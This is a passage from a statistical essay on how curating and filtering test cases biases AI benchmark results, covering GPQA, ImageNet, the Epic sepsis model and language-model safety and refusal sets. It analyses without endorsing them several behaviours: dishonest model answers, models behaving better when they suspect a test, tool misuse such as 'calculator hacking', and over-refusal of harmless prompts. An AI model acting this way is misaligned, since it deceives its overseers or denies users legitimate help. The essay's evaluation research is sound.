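3. They used simple rules to flag suspicious questions, such as those that no model got right, and had five models judge them. Human experts then reviewed the questions that the judges had rejected, and confirmed 1,569 as faulty.

After the removals, 7,262 questions remained. The average score of 27 models fell from 62.0% to 41.7%, while the rank correlation between the scores before and after was 0.98 (1 would mean an identical order). The top three models kept their places, and 21 of the 27 moved by at most one place.

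The rankings in Yuan and colleagues' study held up better than those of Phang and colleagues partly because Yuan and colleagues averaged over models from five companies, so no single model's weaknesses determined which questions stayed. Their models' scores were also much further apart after filtering, ranging from 24% to 65%, compared with 35% to 45% in Phang and colleagues' study. Some of the agreement between the original and filtered rankings is automatic, because the kept questions make up 31% of the original pool.

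The five models that answered without images did not consistently fall in the ranking. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell four places and GPT-5-Mini fell two, but Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini rose two, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose one and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did not move.

Models with close scores can change rank even when the correlation is 0.98. GPT-5 fell from fifth to eighth, behind three models that had been within half a point of it. Yuan and colleagues also say that the filtered set distinguishes models 78% better, but their measure divides the spread of the scores by the average. The spread grew by about 20%, and most of the 78% increase comes from the lower average.

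Yuan and colleagues interpret the 20.3-point drop as evidence that the original scores were inflated. This is convincing for the first filter, since a question that models can answer without the image is a poor test of image understanding. It is less convincing for the second, because a question that nearly every model gets right may still test a real ability. Removing it makes the benchmark better at separating current models but doesn't make the score a better estimate of any ability. The third filter tends to raise scores, because it mainly removes questions that models were getting wrong. The drop combines all three effects. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that filtering with a later panel of models would keep different questions.

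### Human baselines on GPQA Diamond

Regression to the mean affects people's scores too. GPQA Diamond is a 198-question subset of GPQA, a set of 448 four-option science questions written by experts. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the subset keeps the questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Vals AI's leaderboard page, *GPQA Diamond*, defines the second condition as at most one of three non-experts answering correctly.

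If the three non-experts guessed at random, the chance that none was right would be 27/64, the same as the chance that exactly one was right. The questions that pass would therefore be split evenly between those with no correct answers and those with one correct answer out of three, so the non-experts would average 1/6, or 17%. New guessers would get 25% on the same questions, so a model that guesses would appear to beat the non-experts.

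The non-experts scored 34% on the full set, better than guessing, after spending an average of more than 30 minutes per question with web access. Even if every question were equally hard for them, selection alone would reduce their score on the kept questions to about 20%, while new non-experts would still score 34%. The questions surely differ in difficulty, so new non-experts would probably score somewhere in between, but the original non-experts' answers are not enough to determine where.

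The experts' score is biased in the opposite direction. Applied strictly, the rule gives the two validators 100% on the questions it keeps, although experts averaged 65% on the full set. Testing new experts avoids this bias. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions for *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), and its o1 model outscored them. o1 scored 77% to 78%, so the new experts must have scored lower. A later OpenAI article gives the expert baseline for GPQA as 70%.

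Selecting the questions this way biases the comparison between models and people on GPQA Diamond, which many readers use to judge whether a model's score is impressive. It does not bias the models' scores themselves, because the makers did not use those models' answers to select the questions.

### Removing faulty cases

The best reason to remove a case is a wrong label, though correcting the label is better. However, people mostly look for faults where a model fails, which is a problem even though faulty cases are much more common there. In a set of 1,000 questions, 33 would have wrong labels at the 3.3% average that Yuan and colleagues cite from an earlier study of ten benchmarks. If a model answers 90% of the sound questions correctly and always disagrees with the wrong labels, it is marked wrong on about 97 sound questions and all 33 faulty ones, so about a quarter of its apparent failures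 are faults in the benchmark. The real proportion can be similar. Of the 695 questions in Yuan and colleagues' original pool that none of the 12 models got right, 27.8% were faulty.

Adversarial filtering also raises the proportion of wrong labels. A set that kept only the 130 apparent failures would have wrong labels in 25% of its cases, instead of 3.3%.

When models approach a perfect score, a few faulty questions can decide the ranking. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a dataset of worked solutions with deliberate errors, left out seven of the 198 Diamond questions because its experts disagreed with the question writers. On Vals AI's leaderboard of September 2026, the best model scores 95.45%, or about 189 correct answers, and the tenth-ranked model is fewer than five questions behind. Without the seven disputed questions, the best model's accuracy would be between 182/191 = 95.3% and 189/191 =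 99.0%, depending on how many of the seven it answered as the question writers expected.

An audit of failures can also make the whole set look more flawed than it is. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems in which automatic tests decide whether a model's solution is correct. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. This establishes flaws in 82 problems, or only 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share may be higher because the other 362 problems were not audited, but tests that wrongly reject solutions are probably less common among problems that models usually solve.

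Removing even 82 problems would change scores a great deal. If a model solved 400 of the 500 problems and failed all 82 flawed ones, removing them would raise its score from 80% to 400/418 = 95.7%. A test with the opposite fault accepts a wrong solution, which makes the problem look solved, so an audit of frequent failures is unlikely to find it. Removing only the flawed problems that such an audit finds can therefore turn a score that was too low into one that is too high.

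Removing cases after seeing which ones a detector got wrong can inflate its accuracy. Suppose a detector classifies 80 of 100 transcripts correctly, and the team rereads only the 20 mistakes and drops ten as too ambiguous to count. Accuracy rises from 80% to 89% (80/90). If the team had applied the same standard to the 80 correct answers and found half of those ambiguous too, accuracy would have stayed at 80% (40/50). To avoid this bias, reviewers should see all 100 transcripts in random order, without the detector's output, and the team should publish the score with and without the removed cases.

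## From the curated sample to deployment

Even if a team removes no transcripts from its evaluation set and tunes nothing on it, its published results can predict performance in deployment poorly because the team, rather than users, wrote the transcripts. This error is the shift gap (C − D), and it can come from differences in class balance, the mix of inputs within each class, or the meaning of the label.

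### Which measures change

Half of the team's 100 transcripts are dishonest because the team wanted 50 of each kind. In deployment, the share might be one in 100 or one in 10,000. Sensitivity depends only on the positive cases and the false-positive rate only on the negative ones, so neither changes with the class balance if the cases within each class stay the same. The AUROC doesn't change either, since it compares pairs of one positive and one negative case. But accuracy and precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, do change.

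A different mix of inputs within a class can change all of these measures. Suppose 45 of the 50 dishonest answers are blatant lies and five are subtle, and a probe flags 43 of the blatant ones (96%) and three of the subtle ones (60%). Its sensitivity is 46/50 = 92%. If only 20% of the dishonest answers in deployment are blatant, its expected sensitivity falls to 0.2 × 96% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%. Some researchers test classifiers of harmful prompts on an entire dataset held out of training. This reveals such differences between curated sets, but not between a curated set and deployment.

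The label can also mean something different in deployment. The team's labellers might mark an answer as dishonest whenever it contradicts something the model said earlier, while a customer cares only about answers that would mislead someone. Under the customer's definition, some transcripts would change class, so any of the measures could change even on identical inputs.

### Precision when positives are rare

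Class balance is the easiest difference to correct, because it takes only one formula. If π is the share of positive cases, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

**precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)**

A detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% has a precision of 0.475/(0.475 + 0.005), or about 99%, on a balanced set. If one case in 10,000 is positive in deployment, a million cases include 100 positives, of which the detector flags 95, and 999,900 negatives, of which it flags 9,999. Its precision is then 95/10,094, or about 0.9%, so a reviewer has to read about 106 flagged cases to find one positive.

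Accuracy rises from 97% on the balanced set to 99% in use, but a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. For half of the flagged cases to be positive, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* gives the general rule for medicine. If researchers recruit people with and without a disease separately, their data contain no information about how likely the disease is before or after a test.

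The AUROC hides the problem because it averages the sensitivity over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%. The part of the curve below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the total, but when positives are rare, hardly any other part is usable. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore be very different in use:

- Detector A scores 90% of the positives above every negative and can't tell the other 10% from negatives. Its AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.
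- Detector B scores 5% of the negatives above every positive and the other 95% below every positive. Its AUROC is also 0.95.

Detector A can flag 90% of the positives with no false alarms. Detector B has to flag 5% of all negatives before it reaches the first positive, so if one item in 10,000 is positive, its precision cannot exceed 0.2%.

### Negative cases needed for a low false-positive rate

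The team's 50 honest transcripts are far too few to show that a detector's false-positive rate is low enough for deployment. If a detector flags none of n honest transcripts, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. For 50 transcripts, the limit is 5.8%.

To show that its false-alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000, a detector must process 2,995 negative cases without a false alarm. A detector with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass this test 5% of the time, and even one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass only about 74% of the time.

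Measuring the false-alarm rate takes more cases than showing that it is below a limit. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the team would expect about ten false alarms in 10,000 negatives. A count of ten gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. Narrowing the margin of error to a fifth of the rate takes about 96,000 negatives. These numbers assume independent cases, so 3,000 paraphrases of 50 honest answers would not count as 3,000 negatives.

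Negatives are easy to collect when positives are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a dishonest answer, a random sample of 3,000 conversations will usually contain none. The team can run its detector on all 3,000 and read only the ones it flags.

### Clear-cut patients and healthy controls

Medical researchers have studied for decades how the mix of cases within each class affects a test's measured accuracy. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein argued that a diagnostic test can look better than it is at both confirming and ruling out a disease if the study includes too narrow a range of patients with and without it. They also warned of bias when the person who makes the diagnosis knows the test result. One of their two examples was carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein in the blood that had raised hopes of a cancer test. They thought better studies might have prevented both the early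 optimism and the later disappointment.

Later reviews measured the effect by comparing studies of the same test that had different designs. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is

**[s/(1 − s)] / [f/(1 − f)]**

A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% has a diagnostic odds ratio of 4/0.25 = 16. The relative diagnostic odds ratio (RDOR) is the ratio in studies with a design flaw divided by the ratio in studies without it. An RDOR above 1 means the flaw makes tests look better.

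Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 184 studies of 218 tests. A second analysis, published in 2006, covered 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which Lijmer and colleagues had used, so it is an independent check. Only one of the 487 studies had no design flaws. The last column of the table converts each RDOR into the apparent sensitivity and specificity of a test whose true values are both 80%. Specificity is the share of negative cases that a test leaves unflagged.

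| Design | Review | RDOR | 95% interval | An 80% test appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease and a separate control group | 1999 | 3.0 | 2.0–4.5 | 87% |
| Severe cases and healthy controls | 2006 | 4.9 | 0.6–37.3 | 90% |
| Data collected retrospectively | 2006 | 1.6 | 1.1–2.2 | 83% |
| Patients not enrolled consecutively | 2006 | 1.5 | 1.0–2.1 | 83% |
| Patients chosen because a doctor had referred them for the test | 2006 | 0.5 | 0.3–0.9 | 74% |

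The often-quoted 4.9 comes from only five studies in two meta-analyses, and its interval includes the possibility of no effect. The overestimate was severe for a blood test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol. The 1999 figure is more reliable because its interval is much narrower, although it covers a broader group of designs. Together, the two figures are good evidence that separate control groups make tests look better, but a reader can't use either one to correct a particular study.

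The last row shows that selection can also make a test look worse. The 2006 researchers suggested, but could not test, that doctors skip the test for patients who obviously have the disease and for those unlikely to have it, which would leave mostly difficult cases. They gave a similar explanation for the mixed results on non-consecutive enrolment in earlier research. A study overestimates accuracy if it leaves out complicated patients and underestimates it if it leaves out obvious ones to spare them an invasive procedure.

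The RDOR can also miss some biases. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that a flaw that raises sensitivity and lowers specificity may leave the ratio close to 1.

*Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* reviews trials of a blood test for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It compares six trials that had healthy people among the controls with four in which every control was ill with similar symptoms but had no infection. The AUROC was 0.90 (95% interval 0.88 to 0.92) in the first group and 0.85 (0.82 to 0.88) in the second. The paper calls the two similar and does not test the difference. But if each person with sepsis is paired with each control, the test ranks 15% of the pairs in the wrong order in the second group, compared with 10% in the first. The trials may also have differed in other ways, so the healthy controls may not explain the whole difference.

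An evaluation set that pairs transcripts of blatant lies, written for the purpose, with honest answers to easy questions is like a medical study that compares severe cases with healthy controls.

### External validation of the Epic sepsis model

A more direct way to find the shift gap is external validation, or testing a finished model on cases from a site that was not involved in developing it. The Epic sepsis model is a well-documented example. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018 to warn hospital staff about patients who may be developing sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites.

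In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, and at the alert threshold they examined, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a false-positive rate of 17% and a precision of 12%. On a balanced set, the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would have given a precision of 66%.

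The AUROC was also low outside Michigan. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined 11 sets of results from three studies and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70). Individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Each was based on more than 30,000 cases, so sampling error can't explain that range.

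Part of the gap between Epic's figures and the later ones comes from how sepsis was defined. One of the 2021 researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but defined sepsis by billing codes alone. He considered that definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

The timing of predictions also affects how accurate the model appears. Its first version used antibiotics as an input, and doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later evaluation on 77,000 adults. The model appears accurate if the evaluation counts predictions made after patients have had tests or treatment for sepsis. Those predictions are easy to get right but come too late to help. An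 evaluation that includes them has a different mix of inputs from the one the model would see when an early warning is still useful.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, counting only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The study set each health system's alert threshold to give 60% sensitivity.

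| Health system | Share with sepsis | AUROC | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

This time the external AUROCs were about as good as Epic's own (0.83 to 0.86), but precision was still low. Although MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, its precision was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. With Oregon's sepsis rate, MetroHealth's precision would have been about 50%.

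On a scale from 0 to 100, the score threshold that gave a sensitivity of 60% was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could therefore get a very different sensitivity.

The table also leaves out patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues excluded them on Epic's recommendation, which removed between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases. A hospital that wants to know what share of all its sepsis cases the model catches in time would need to count the excluded cases as missed. At Michigan, where the exclusion removed 30%, this would lower the sensitivity from 60% to about 42%.

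The class balance also depends on what counts as one case. The table counts each hospital encounter once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. If each score is a separate case, and a case is positive when sepsis follows within four hours, precision falls to between 2% and 4% and the AUROC falls to between 0.75 and 0.86. A paper that reports a single figure for such a model should state what it counted as one case.

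### The ImageNet replication and its reanalysis

In the sepsis studies, the patients, labels and timing all differed at once. The ImageNet replication is more controlled, because Recht and colleagues copied the original procedure. One step in the filtering may account for most of the 11 to 14 points of accuracy the models lost on the new images.

In that step, Recht and colleagues showed crowd workers a grid of 48 images and the name of a class, such as "goldfish", and asked them to select the images in that class. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency. A low frequency suggests that the image is confusing or that its label is wrong. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, reviewed each set by hand to remove wrong labels, and compared the models' average accuracy on each set with their average accuracy on the original images.

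| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest selection frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Same selection frequencies as the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |

The choice of rule moved average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the whole range among the neural networks they tested, excluding the oldest design. The well-known drop comes from the third set, which they intended as the faithful copy. Its images had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the originals (0.73 against 0.71), so the two sets should have been about equally hard.

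Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, attribute this to noise in the selection frequencies, which causes regression to the mean, as it does in adversarial filtering. Recht and colleagues had about ten workers judge each image, so an image that 70% of all workers would select could get nine votes out of ten by chance. The original ImageNet images had already passed a strict filter, while the new candidates came from an image search and included many poor ones. When a new image and an original image both get nine votes, chance is more likely to have raised the new image's count. Matching the two sets on observed votes therefore produces new images with lower true selection frequencies than the originals.

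Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of coins that always land heads. After ten flips of each coin, a few fair coins will have landed heads every time, and only new flips can distinguish them from the rigged ones. For the same reason, the average of 0.73 could not show the problem, because it came from the same votes that Recht and colleagues had used to choose the images.

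Engstrom and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model. Suppose the true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among the candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution, which has more high values, among the original images. With n workers per image, the matched set is then a mixture:

**n/(n + α + β) of the original distribution and (α + β)/(n + α + β) of the candidates' distribution**

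If α and β are both 2, using ten workers per image leaves 29% of the mixture unfiltered, and using 40 leaves 9%. The matching is exact only with infinitely many workers.

To test the explanation, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were harder to recognise. Both figures are higher than before, probably because Engstrom and colleagues screened their workers more strictly. But they found signs of the same bias in Recht and colleagues' data. When they repeated the matching with only five workers per image, the gap in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as the explanation predicts.

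They then estimated how well the models would do if the new images had the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. When they used the 40 new judgements directly, the average gap fell from 11.7 points to 5.7. This correction is still too small, because 40 judgements are also noisy. The jackknife, a standard correction for small samples, reduced the gap to 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the noise reduced it to 3.6, with a margin of 1.5. By the last estimate, about 8 of the 11.7 points came from the matching.

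This also weakens one argument against overfitting. After the correction, each point gained on the old images corresponds to 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new ones, instead of about 1.1. Later models still show no sign of diminishing returns on the new images, but they no longer clearly gain more there. The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting, from real differences between the images, or from noise that the model leaves out, such as some workers selecting more images than others regardless of what they see. The original images had also passed two rounds of judging, years apart and perhaps by different standards, while the new ones had passed only one.

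*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) offers a rival explanation. Many images show several objects, but the benchmark accepts only one label, so a model can name an object correctly and still be marked wrong. The paper attributes a substantial part of the drop to a higher share of such images in the new set. It cites an earlier estimate, based on 1,000 images from each set, that put the share at 30.0% in the original set and 34.4% in the new one. That difference of 4.4 percentage points can lower accuracy by at most 4.4 points, so on those figures it can't be the main cause. The two explanations may overlap, since workers may be less likely to select an image that shows several objects.

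The same error can easily occur in small sets. If a team writes new transcripts and keeps those whose rating from a single judge matches the ratings of its old transcripts, the new set will differ from the old one in the quality the team meant to hold constant.

### Reweighting the curated set

Engstrom and colleagues' correction is a form of reweighting, which makes some test cases count more than others so that the set resembles another mix. To estimate performance in use, the team gives each case x the weight

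**w(x) = p_use(x) / p_sample(x)**

where p_use is how common such cases are in use and p_sample is how common they are in the curated set. The estimated accuracy is then the total weight of the correctly classified cases divided by the total weight of all cases.

The method assumes covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs is different in deployment but any given input has the same label. It therefore can't correct for a difference in what the label means.

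Reweighting makes the estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted cases dominate it. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

**n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²**

Of the 50 dishonest transcripts, 45 are blatant and five are subtle. If 80% of dishonest answers in deployment are subtle, each subtle transcript gets a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8 and each blatant one 0.2/0.9 = 0.22. The weights add up to 50 and their squares to about 322, so the effective sample size is 50²/322, or about 8.

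| Share of subtle answers in use | Estimated sensitivity | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (as in the set) | 92% | 50 |
| 20% | 88% | 45 |
| 50% | 78% | 18 |
| 80% | 67% | 8 |
| 100% | 60% | 5 |

The standard error in the fourth row is about 17 points. If the probe had caught one more of the five subtle answers, the estimate would have been 83% instead of 67%.

The team also has to know the weights. In the example, it needs only the share of subtle answers in deployment, which it can't learn from its own set. For richer inputs, a common approach is to train a classifier to distinguish curated cases from unlabelled deployment cases and turn its output into weights. But with 100 transcripts and thousands of activations, the classifier will probably separate the two groups almost perfectly. The weights will then be close to zero for most cases and mostly noise for the others. Weights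 based on noisy measurements can also leave part of the difference uncorrected, as with the 40 workers per image.

Reweighting cannot recover a type of case that the filter removed entirely, because p_sample is zero and there is no case to weight. Suppose 30% of the dishonest answers in deployment mislead by leaving something out, and the team's judge rejected every transcript of that type. The reweighted score then applies only to the other 70%. Sensitivity on the missing 30% is unknown, so overall sensitivity could be anywhere within a range 30 points wide. The effective sample size does not reflect this gap, because it depends only on the remaining cases. If those are in the right proportions, all the weights are equal and n_eff is still 50.

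### Labelling a random sample from use

A random sample of deployment cases needs no weights, and it includes types of case that the team never thought of. Eight dishonest answers drawn at random would give roughly as much information about sensitivity as the 50 curated ones reweighted to 80% subtle answers. Labelling real cases also tests the label's definition, since labellers will soon notice if it doesn't fit what users ask.

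The amount of labeling depends on how common the positives are. If 10% of answers are dishonest, the team has to label about 80 random answers to find eight dishonest ones, which is less work than writing 100 transcripts. If one answer in 10,000 is dishonest, the team has to label about 80,000.

When positives are rare, the team could read only the flagged cases, but this would not measure sensitivity. If 100,000 random answers include ten dishonest ones, the detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags about 1,000 honest answers and nine or ten dishonest ones. Reading all of these gives good estimates of the precision and the false-positive rate, but any dishonest answers the detector missed are among the other 99,000. If the team labels 500 of those at random and finds none dishonest, up to 0.6% of the 99,000 could still be dishonest. That would mean about 590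 missed answers and a sensitivity below 2%.

When positives are this rare, the team can measure the false-positive rate on random cases from deployment but still needs curated cases to estimate sensitivity. It can improve the random sample by labelling a larger share of the high-scoring answers, including those just below the threshold, and weighting each labelled answer by one over its probability of selection. Unlike the weights for a curated set, these are known exactly because the team set the probabilities. No type of case is excluded as long as every answer has some chance of selection.

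## Safety benchmarks built from harmful and harmless prompts

Most researchers who test the safety of language models can't randomly sample users' conversations, because developers keep them private. Most public safety benchmarks are therefore curated sets of prompts. Their makers write harmful requests or collect them from earlier datasets and from red-teaming exercises, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The makers then screen the requests, remove duplicates and often add harmless prompts for comparison.

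Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, drew on 31 public sources of harmful requests and kept 183,660 distinct ones. They dropped requests shorter than 15 or longer than 400 characters and screened out the most severe content. Each of these steps is a case filter. Such screening is sensible for a public dataset, but a score on the remaining prompts is no evidence about long requests or the most severe ones.

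Researchers use these sets to measure how many harmful prompts a language model refuses, or they use the harmful and harmless prompts together to train and test a classifier that flags malicious input. In either case, the choice of prompts can make a system look safer or less safe than it is.

### Near-duplicates in refusal sets

AdvBench, with 520 prompts, and HarmBench are two of the best-known sets for measuring refusals. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measures how similar each prompt is to the others in its set. More than 45% of AdvBench prompts are near-copies of another prompt at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% are at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench prompts are unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. HarmBench has fewer duplicates than AdvBench, but at 0.85 they still make up 16%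 of the set, compared with 3.5% of the GSM8K sample it was compared with. No threshold is generally accepted, so the comparison with GSM8K is more informative than any single percentage.

Near-duplicate prompts reduce the effective sample size. Suppose the 520 prompts form groups of five, and a model's results within a group have a correlation of 0.8. The design effect formula then gives an effective sample size of 520/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 124 independent prompts. If the model refuses all 520, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 2.4%, compared with 0.6% if all the prompts were independent.

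Golchin and Wetter argue that duplication also makes safety scores too high. Duplication alone widens the margin of error, but it raises the average score only if models refuse the repeated requests more often than the others, which is plausible when the repeated requests are the most obviously harmful ones. Golchin and Wetter also found that refusal rates on these sets depend heavily on overtly harmful wording, so a high rate can make a model look safer than it is.

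The benchmarks also overlap, because later developers drew on AdvBench and HarmBench for their own sets. A model that does well on several of them has not necessarily passed several independent tests.

### Hard prompts and production traffic

Selecting prompts for difficulty creates the opposite problem. In the 2025 system card, or safety report, for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI wrote that its recent models performed close to perfectly on its standard set of disallowed requests, so it introduced a harder set, the Production Benchmarks. The GPT-5 card described these as conversations "representative of production data", which a reader could easily take to mean average traffic. In the 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI clarified that it built the set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

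Selecting prompts in this way makes a model look less safe than it is in ordinary use, and can make a new model look safer than its predecessor when the two are equally safe. Suppose each model has two prompts in every 10,000 that it answers unsafely half the time, so both fail on one prompt in 10,000 overall. If half of these prompts are the same for both models, a benchmark made from the old model's failures gives the old model a failure rate of 50% on a fresh attempt and the new one 25%. This is the same penalty that adversarial filtering imposes on its reference model, and a reader could mistake it for progress between releases.

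Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared hard prompts with actual traffic in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took random conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers graded its real replies in the same way. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

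The simulation was compared with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of production prompts that had previously made a model misbehave. In 13 cases, the frequency of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven of these cases (54%), which is about chance, and the simulation did so in 12 (92%).

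Both methods made predictions for the same 13 cases, which is a small sample, and only the cases where their predictions differed can show which method is better. The totals imply either five such cases, with the simulation right in all five, or seven, with the simulation right in six. A two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.06 for the first possibility and 0.13 for the second. The result is stronger evidence that hard prompts predict poorly than that the simulation predicts well.

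Williams and colleagues also tried to predict rates. For GPT-5.4, they converted scores on the hard prompts into production rates using the relationship between the two in earlier models. The simulation was closer to the real rate than these estimates in six of nine categories of disallowed content. But across all 20 categories, it was no better on average than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model calls its search tool just to do arithmetic. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

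The traffic in this comparison is itself a filtered sample. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to learn from their data, and excluded business customers, programming tools, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. The measured rates therefore describe a large part of ChatGPT use, but may be wrong where a model handles files or works through software.

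Models can also recognise a test. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected they were being evaluated far more often in traditional tests than in simulated or real conversations. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will overstate its safety, which could partly offset the effect of choosing hard prompts. OpenAI has started using simulation alongside its targeted tests and red-teaming, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

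Researchers outside the company can approximate the method with public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used a random sample of about 100,000 WildChat conversations, which volunteers had shared in 2023 and 2024. They had five recent OpenAI models write new replies and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in production. The predictions were typically wrong by a factor of three to four, which is large for any one rate, but the rates covered four orders of magnitude. For six categories connected with tool use and long tasks, which rarely occur in WildChat, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

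Hard prompts may still rank models roughly correctly. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge replies to WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four companies. They could compare the order of 11 of these with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the rank correlation was 0.97. The 11 models came from several companies and generations, so their differences were probably larger than those between successive GPT-5 releases, which the hard prompts failed to predict. Sheahan and Carroll are also unsure whether Petri's overall score mainly reflects serious misbehaviour or more ordinary faults that both methods detect.

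### Harmless prompts that models refuse

A model that refused everything would have a perfect score on a set of harmful prompts, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that a model declines to answer. OR-Bench is one benchmark built for this purpose. Since current models answer nearly all ordinary harmless prompts, makers of over-refusal sets look for harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Some sets have a hard subset of only the prompts that chosen models refused.

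That rule is adversarial filtering applied to refusals, so it exaggerates over-refusal, most of all for the models used to select the prompts. Suppose a tenth of a large pool of harmless prompts are borderline for a reference model, which refuses those half the time and never refuses the rest. It therefore refuses 5% of the pool. If it is run again on those refused prompts, it refuses 50% of them, while an equally cautious model with unrelated borderline prompts refuses only 5%.

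Selecting the supposedly harmless prompts that a reference model refuses also concentrates labelling mistakes. If 1% of the pool is actually harmful, and the model refuses all of those prompts but only 5% of the rest, the mislabelled prompts make up about 17% of the hard subset (1 / (1 + 0.05 × 99)). A model that correctly refuses them looks over-cautious. Requiring several models to refuse a prompt makes the selection depend less on chance, but probably makes this problem worse, since careful models tend to agree on requests that really are harmful.

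A hard subset is still useful for finding what triggers needless refusals, but its refusal rate doesn't measure the share of ordinary users who would have a harmless request refused. The same applies to a classifier's false-positive rate on such prompts.

### Words that reveal the label

The harmful and harmless prompts used to test a classifier often come from different places, so the two groups differ in vocabulary as well as in harm. A bag-of-words classifier counts the words in each prompt and ignores their order, so it can't detect who is doing what to whom. Its accuracy therefore measures how well vocabulary alone separates the two groups.

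Wu and Wei collected 26 public safety datasets covering toxic comments, jailbreaks (text meant to make a model break its safety rules), malicious instructions to AI agents, deceptive answers and other topics. They could score 14 of them with a bag-of-words classifier, keeping related texts, such as those from one conversation, in the same fold. The AUROCs ranged from 0.70 to 1.00.

They also trained a probe on the activations of the language model Qwen2.5-7B. With only 32 labelled examples, the probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 on seven of the 14 datasets. With the largest number of labels available, it reached at least 0.898 on all 14.

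Wu and Wei conclude that the words reveal the labels. That is fair for the datasets with scores near 1.00 but too strong for the one at 0.70, where word counts put 30% of the pairs in the wrong order. The results also don't show that the probe relied on vocabulary. A probe could also learn from 32 examples because the language model already represents harm clearly, and both explanations predict the same score on these sets.

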